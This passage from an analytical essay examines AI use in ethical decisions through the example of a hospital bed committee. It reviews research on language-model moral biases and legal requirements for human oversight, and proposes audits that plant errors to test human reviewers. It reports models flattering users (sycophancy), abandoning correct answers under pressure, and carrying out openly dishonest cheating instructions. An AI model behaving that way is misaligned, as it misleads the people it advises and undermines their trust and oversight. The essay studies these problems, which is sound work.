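| Tell your friend to put the deer down? | Stop your friend from doing it? | Result |
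|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies both times |
| No | Yes | The deer lives both times |
| No | No | You do nothing both times, and the deer's fate depends on the wording |
| Yes | Yes | You act both times, and the deer's fate depends on the wording |

Eight models answered "no" to both questions in 6.3 to 55.0% of 218 situations. Larger models usually did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least often, but it answered "yes" to both in 22.7% of situations, so it had partly replaced one inconsistency with another. The 218 situations were also selected as likely to reveal the bias. In random samples from the wider set, the average rate of answering "no" to both was about 17%, compared with 30% in the selected situations.

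In this design, "no" always means doing nothing, so the design can't distinguish a preference for inaction from the habit of answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Either would be a problem for the bed committee, because the model could end up defending whatever rule the hospital already had. It might say "no" to replacing first come, first served with a lottery, but also say "no" to the reverse change if the hospital already used a lottery.

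Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models give way to social pressure, such as being told that experts or most people prefer the other answer. They compared two rates:

A = share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure / share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure

On a measure where 1 means that a model gives way equally often whether the pressure is right or wrong, nine models averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan call the second result "directional blindness".

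But the models' moral answers matched the test's answer key only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about what guessing would achieve on questions with two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, it should give way equally often whether the key marks its answer right or wrong, so A would be about 1 even if the model had firm moral views of its own. The experiment is better evidence that some models give way easily. Under strong misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2% of the moral answers that had matched the key and GPT-4o abandoned 13.1%, although the pressure included no reason to change.

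### The reasons models give

For MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas, philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each case, listing 10 to 30 criteria that a good analysis should meet. Models that answered the dilemmas earned about 60 to 75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers were trying to list everything relevant while the models were writing an answer. They gave the models the philosophers' task instead.

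| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in the model's own marking scheme | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

This is close to the measure of coverage the bed committee needed, which is the share of relevant considerations that at least one draft addresses. A model asked to list considerations finds most of those a philosopher would list, and far more than it includes in an ordinary answer. The committee should therefore ask for the list separately.

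The two Llama models are tiny by current standards but score close to the best, which is a reason for some caution about the results. Perhaps a long, fairly general checklist covers most of what philosophers write, or the AI judge that compared the lists was generous. In either case, the test is a poor measure of which models understand a dilemma well.

Zhu and Lazar also counted points that only one side had listed. Across 100 cases, 11 models produced a total of 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, and missed 2,542 of theirs, or about five extra points and two missing ones per list. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points counted as unique and may have favoured its own lists, which had the largest advantage. The counts also don't measure importance, so a model could add five trivial points and miss one that decides the case.

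Some of the low marks for ordinary answers were due to the philosophers' marking schemes. According to Zhu and Lazar, 44% of the human marking schemes broke MoReBench's own rule that points should be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 percentage points on average. The researchers take this as evidence that models can weigh considerations as well as list them. It is weaker evidence of weighing than of listing, because a marking scheme can check whether an answer discusses a conflict between fairness and survival, but not whether it weighs the two correctly.

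### The same tests for people

People, including professional philosophers, fail some of these tests too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one, you can save five people by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and in the other by pulling a switch that sends the trolley towards one person. Those who read about the footbridge first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2012 that the order affected philosophers as much as everyone else, and in a 2015 follow-up that asking them to reflect before answering didn't remove the effect.

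Most people accept pulling the switch more readily than pushing the man, and *A moral Turing test* treats this as a framing effect that language models reproduce. This preference is less clearly a failure than the effect of question order. Many philosophers think that using a man's body to stop a trolley really is worse than diverting it, but hardly anybody thinks that the order of two questions could make it worse.

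People also contradict themselves when asked the same question again. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. On controversial pairs, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested contradicted themselves in 4 to 13% of cases when given the same text again. The questions differed, so these figures don't show that models are more consistent, but people have no obvious advantage.

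Disagreement between people can be much larger. In 1974, fifty American federal judges read identical files on twenty defendants and said what sentence they would give. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, reports that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. The two judges heard different applicants, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance differences between their cases.

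If a single model decided every case, decisions would no longer depend on which consultant was on duty. But a biased model would repeat its bias for every patient, whereas twenty consultants with different leanings would not all fail the same group. In direct comparisons, people also did better than the models in some respects, showing less omission bias, no bias towards answering "no", and no systematic response to an added emotion.

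We also cannot assume that people's stated reasons led to their verdicts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgement usually starts with a quick intuition, and that people find reasons for it afterwards. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a similar doubt about models' explanations. A committee can test a stated reason, whether it comes from a person or a model, by changing a fact the reason depends on and seeing whether the verdict changes.

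### Does people's judgement stay their own?

These comparisons treat the person and the machine as separate judges, but a committee that uses AI will read its advice before it votes. One way to measure the influence of advice is to give people arguments for one side or the other at random:

influence = share who approve after advice in favour − share who approve after advice against

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used trolley dilemmas to test whether ChatGPT's advice affects people's moral judgement. ChatGPT had argued at different times for and against sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and then asked for a verdict. People's verdicts moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

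About 80% said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. But the verdicts people thought they would have given also leaned towards the advice, so they had underestimated its influence. A committee member who sincerely says she made up her own mind may therefore be mistaken.

Being influenced isn't a fault in itself. If a member learns from the software that a rule harms dialysis patients, checks this and changes her vote, she has reasoned well. The problem in Krügel's experiment was that people's approval of a killing depended partly on which of two opposite answers the chatbot happened to give. People who had read both answers could have judged the arguments better.

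AI advice can also be biased towards the person asking for it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models, given opposite accounts of the same Reddit disputes, supported both sides in nearly half of cases. In a later paper in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than people did. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again.

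Yet models don't always take the narrator's side. They often blamed the narrator more when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong. This result may differ from Cheng's because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a formal verdict on a story, while Cheng's participants asked for advice about their own lives. If so, a model is more likely to approve when a consultant asks whether she was right to overrule the lottery than when a colleague submits the same case without saying whose decision it was.

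A model may be persuasive without flattering anybody. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a paper not yet peer reviewed, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and was almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuasive skill works equally well for good and bad conclusions, so the committee can't treat being convinced as a sign that the software is right.

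Shared influence also weakens a group without its members noticing. Suppose that one of two bed rules is right and that each of five members would choose it 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote would then be right about 84% of the time. If an adviser that is right 80% of the time persuaded all five, each member would become more reliable, but the committee would be right only 80% of the time. Real members already share some blind spots, so the loss would be smaller. But if every hospital used the same adviser, it could have this effect on all their committees at once.

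Delegating a task to a machine can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned more. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. When people only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them gain from a lie without telling it or spelling it out, fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

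Language models didn't make up for this. They carried out openly dishonest instructions most of the time, while human agents did so less than half the time. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the request helped most, but some models still cheated. Reporting die rolls for small sums is very different from making medical decisions, but a manager who tells software to "keep waiting times within the target" gives a similar kind of instruction, and the software might meet the target by reclassifying patients. A clerk asked to reclassify patients might refuse, and would at least know what the manager was asking for.

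### Listing, applying and weighing

The evidence for using machines in ethical work is strongest for listing considerations. Current models find most of the considerations that philosophers find and add more, at almost no cost, and a person can discard a trivial one in seconds. The models still miss some, so a committee that used only a model's list would miss them too.

Whether people or models are better at applying a settled rule depends on how precisely the committee has written it. If the rule is a lottery among patients whose chances of survival are within five percentage points of one another, ordinary software can apply it identically every time, without judgement from a person or a language model. If the rule forbids "an unreasonable burden on disabled patients", a person or a model has to interpret it. Both are inconsistent when they judge cases without a written rule, but none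 of these experiments tested how well either applies a hospital's own rule. A hospital could measure their consistency by giving its consultants and the model some cases twice, in different words, and counting how many verdicts change. It wouldn't need to know which verdicts are right.

Neither people nor AI models have proved better at weighing contested values. Models differ most from people where people disagree with one another, but that isn't evidence that the models are wrong. Readers like the models' advice, but that doesn't show the advice is good, because readers also like flattery. People's record doesn't prove that their judgement is superior either, as the extortion sentences show. Defending human judgement on the grounds that people are better at ethics therefore relies on an unproven claim. The argument that the hospital and its public have the right to choose their own criteria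 doesn't rely on that claim.

But that argument holds only if the choice is theirs, and people can't reliably tell how much a machine's advice has influenced them. Members of the bed committee could ask the software for considerations on every side and write down how they would weigh them before anyone asks it which rule is best. If they change their minds after reading its answer, they will have a record of what they thought before and can ask one another which reason persuaded them.

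## What legal requirements of human oversight achieve

Writing down its own views before consulting the software would be voluntary for the bed committee. For some other decisions, the law requires a person to take part. Some of these rules only require the person to be present, while others require that the person be able to change the result, which takes information, competence, time and the authority to refuse the result.

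### When a score already counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree, as the automatic refusal of an online loan application does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

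The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and then claim that a person had decided. European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines revised in 2018, which require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and that the review be more than a token gesture.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a second loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked the agency for the data behind that information. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but withheld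 the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score largely determined whether the applicant got one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the details.

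This makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a person later in the process. But the judgment doesn't specify how often a bank must depart from the scores before they stop determining its decisions. It doesn't ban credit scoring either, since an agency may still rely on one of the exceptions. The GDPR may also change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers were still negotiating proposed amendments in August 2026.

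Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, make clear that a token reviewer isn't enough, but they also allow fully automated decisions in more cases than before. The stricter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it informs the person and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Ministers can also define by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

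### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and emergency triage. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text as amended to July 2026, requires a company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system safely. The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

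When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of false matches, the two together would catch 84%. They would catch fewer if both misjudged the same blurred photographs. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest.

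Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, questions whether awareness is the right target. A doctor who knows about automation bias can still miss an error because she has forty files to read before lunch. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act makes the supplier responsible for awareness, although much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use the system. The supplier can improve the screen, but the hospital decides how many files each doctor gets. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, so that suppliers and users would both have to act on it. This would be better than a warning notice, since laboratory experiments have found that reminders do little.

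These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their August 2026 start because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. A private employer could install hiring software in 2029 without these oversight duties if the supplier first sold it in 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same regulation weakened a general duty on AI training, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI instead of ensuring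 it.

### Dismissals and weapons

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer that "primarily relies" on such an output must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The employer must also give the worker a written notice, and the worker can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

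This gives the reviewer's doubts unusual force, because failing to find support for the output is enough to block it. However, the law doesn't define "primarily relies", and an employer might claim that its software was only one factor among several. The reviewer may also corroborate the output with the data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse scanner logs a worker as idle whenever its battery fails. The software gives him a low productivity score, and the reviewer sees hours of idleness in the scanner's log and confirms the score. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to speak to the worker or look at his completed orders, which the law permits but doesn't seem to require.

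A stricter earlier draft required an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used a system's output to assist in such a decision, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that lawmakers also dropped protections for gig workers. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the law doesn't cover hiring or promotion, which a bill the governor vetoed in 2025 would have included.

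The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use an autonomous weapon, which then selects individual targets itself. The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training and controls that operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some are exempt, such as certain supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks.

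This is closer to setting the rules for allocating hospital beds than to approving each allocation. It can work if the commander can predict what the weapon will do, but it gives little protection if the situation changes after launch in a way neither the commander nor the designers foresaw. The directive is also an internal policy, so the department can revise it without an act of Congress.

### Being present and being able to refuse

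| Rule | Can the person change the result? | Information and skill | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, for some permitted automated decisions | Left to guidelines | 2018 |
| UK data law | Implied by "meaningful" | Not spelled out | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, including by stopping the system | Both required | December 2027 or August 2028 |
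| California's dismissal law | Yes, by failing to corroborate | Supporting evidence required | July 2027 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, though not for every target | Clear controls and training required | 2012, revised 2023 |

All five require more than a person's mere presence, although the two data protection laws leave most of the detail to regulators and courts. None sets a minimum time for each case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could therefore appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority to refuse and still send that person more cases than anyone could read.

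Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem as a simple condition. Careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the time each needs and C is the reviewing time available. If 10,000 bed allocations need ten minutes each, they take about 1,667 hours, roughly a full working year for one doctor. A hospital that allows 400 hours has set the average review at 2.4 minutes, whatever its oversight policy promises.

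Naito acknowledges that the condition is an untested model, but there is related evidence from patent offices. When promotions left examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Workloads can also rise quickly where anyone may submit work. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the workload grew by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would delay the overload by only 2.6 years. A hospital is less exposed to this problem because the number of patients limits the number of decisions.

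### Does a human in the loop excuse a bad system?

Ben Green made the best-known case against these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that restricted solely automated decisions, stressed that officials keep their discretion, or required meaningful human input. He argues first that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, as the experiments on reviewers suggest. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints that its software is inaccurate or unfair by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and so avoid fixing or abandoning the software.

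Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores in sentencing, provided that a score didn't determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about the tool's limits. The court relied on the judge's discretion as a safeguard, but a judge who can't see how a score was calculated has little basis for deciding how much to discount it.

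If the software causes harm, the public may blame the official who signed off, whom Elish would call a moral crumple zone. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

Green wants institutions to take over the main responsibility for oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For bed allocation, the hospital would have to test whether its consultants catch the software's errors before it could list their signatures as a safeguard. If they caught few, the hospital would have to find a different safeguard or not use the software.

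Some scholars reply that poor oversight is a reason to design it better. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), say an effective overseer needs power over the system's effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. These proposals differ from Green's position mainly in emphasis. Green would accept human oversight that had evidence behind it, and an agency could test Laux's safeguards in the way Green demands.

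A stronger reply is that an applicant who contests a decision can point to the error, such as a debt she never owed, whereas an overseer with 200 files doesn't know which one is wrong. The woman in the SCHUFA case used the GDPR to seek an explanation that no bank employee could have given her. Green's criticism therefore weakens the case for requiring routine sign-off more than the case for helping people appeal, though appeals don't help people who don't know that anything went wrong.

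Approval before adoption has limits too. It can't reveal a fault that appears two years later, so somebody still has to look for faults after adoption. A public vote might also legitimise a bad system, as a signature does, if the agency's evidence is poor and few voters read it.

### What override rates can and can't tell us

Officials in several public systems rarely depart from the computer's answer. In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess how likely a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner is to be attacked again. Officers answer a set of questions, and the software calculates a risk level that affects how much protection she gets. They kept the computed level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study that the journalist Michele Catanzaro described for AlgorithmWatch in 2020. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the other 5% of cases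 don't show how often they thought it too high.

In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend or become violent, and its assessments can influence parole decisions. La Vanguardia, a newspaper, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm in only 3.2% of cases. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help, and clerks changed fewer than 1% of the results. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that clerks lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. The bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied overrode far more recommendations, 18%, and mostly made worse decisions by doing so.

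It is tempting to call the Spanish and Polish officials rubber stamps. But if the software is nearly always right, careful officials will nearly always agree with it. The arithmetic shows why the rate alone can't settle the matter:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that people override, and f is the share of correct outputs that they override. Two hypothetical offices each have 1,000 cases and an override rate of 5%.

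| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 48 (80%) | 15 (5%) |
| Right outputs overridden | 2 | 35 |
| All overrides | 50 | 50 |

Officials in one office have good software and catch most of its mistakes. In another office, the software is bad and officials do no better than chance at choosing which cases to override.

Bad outcomes alone don't settle the question either. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in The New York Times in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Even a useful tool can produce such an alarming figure. Suppose 90,000 women are rated low and nine of them are killed, while 10,000 are rated higher and eight of them are killed. The low group would account for nine of the 17 deaths, although women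 in the higher group were eight times as likely to die. Police protection complicates the comparison further, because it may save some women whom the tool correctly rates as high-risk.

A better test is whether officials override the software more often when it is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova checked this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), using a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that gave some wrong scores to workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is some of the best field evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. However, the workers didn't catch every wrong score, and they also had the caller's account and the family's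 records, which a consultant with a single screen may lack.

### An audit with planted errors

Organisations can plant errors to test their reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, because most can't wait for an accident to provide the test. In a hypothetical audit, a hospital tests the 20 consultants who approve its bed allocations. Over three months, each reviews ten allocations with a planted error and ten that a panel has confirmed as correct, mixed in with ordinary work. The files come from old cases with the identifying details changed, and the system blocks them from affecting real patients. The consultants know that the hospital is running an audit but not which files belong to it.

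| Planted error | Files | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a figure on the same screen | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Uses an out-of-date result stored elsewhere | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Leaves an eligible patient off the list | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Total | 200 | 108 | 54% |

The margin of error on the total runs from about 47% to 61%, and would be somewhat wider if some consultants were much better than others. But 54% describes the errors that the hospital chose to plant. If investigations of past mistakes suggest that 10% of the software's real errors are of the first kind, 60% of the second and 30% of the third, the expected catch rate in ordinary work is

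0.10 × 85% + 0.60 × 40% + 0.30 × 20% = 38.5%

An auditor who wanted a flattering result could therefore plant mostly obvious errors. A regulator should ask for the results for each type of error and the evidence used to choose the mix of errors.

The effect of human review also depends on how often the consultants reject correct allocations. Suppose they reject 12 of the 200 correct ones, or 6%. If the software gets 5% of 10,000 allocations wrong, the consultants would catch about 193 of its 500 errors but also reject 570 correct allocations. If the consultants' own answer replaced the software's after each rejection, and they corrected every error they caught, the hospital would have 877 errors instead of 500. If each rejected case went instead to a second doctor who always decided correctly, only the 307 missed errors would remain, but that doctor would have to read 763 cases, which would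 take 191 hours at 15 minutes each. The same consultants could therefore reduce or increase the number of errors, depending on what happens after they reject an allocation.

The hospital could also use the audit to interpret its override rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

e = (override rate − f) / (c − f)

If consultants reject 7.6% of ordinary allocations, the software's estimated error rate is (7.6 − 6) / (38.5 − 6), or about 5%. But with only 200 correct files, the true rate at which consultants reject correct files (f) could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%, so the software's error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 12%. To get a useful figure, the hospital would need many more correct files or a direct check of a random sample of allocations.

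The hospital should use the audit result to change how the work is done. It could put the date of each test result beside the allocation and have separate software search for missing patients, then repeat the audit to see whether the two low catch rates had risen. It could also halve the number of files per consultant in one ward to find out whether lack of time was the problem. It should not start by punishing the consultants with the lowest scores, because frightened consultants may reject more allocations, including correct ones.

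The committee could test whether members notice a breach of its written criteria by planting a draft that contains one, though no audit can determine whether they weigh survival against equal treatment correctly.
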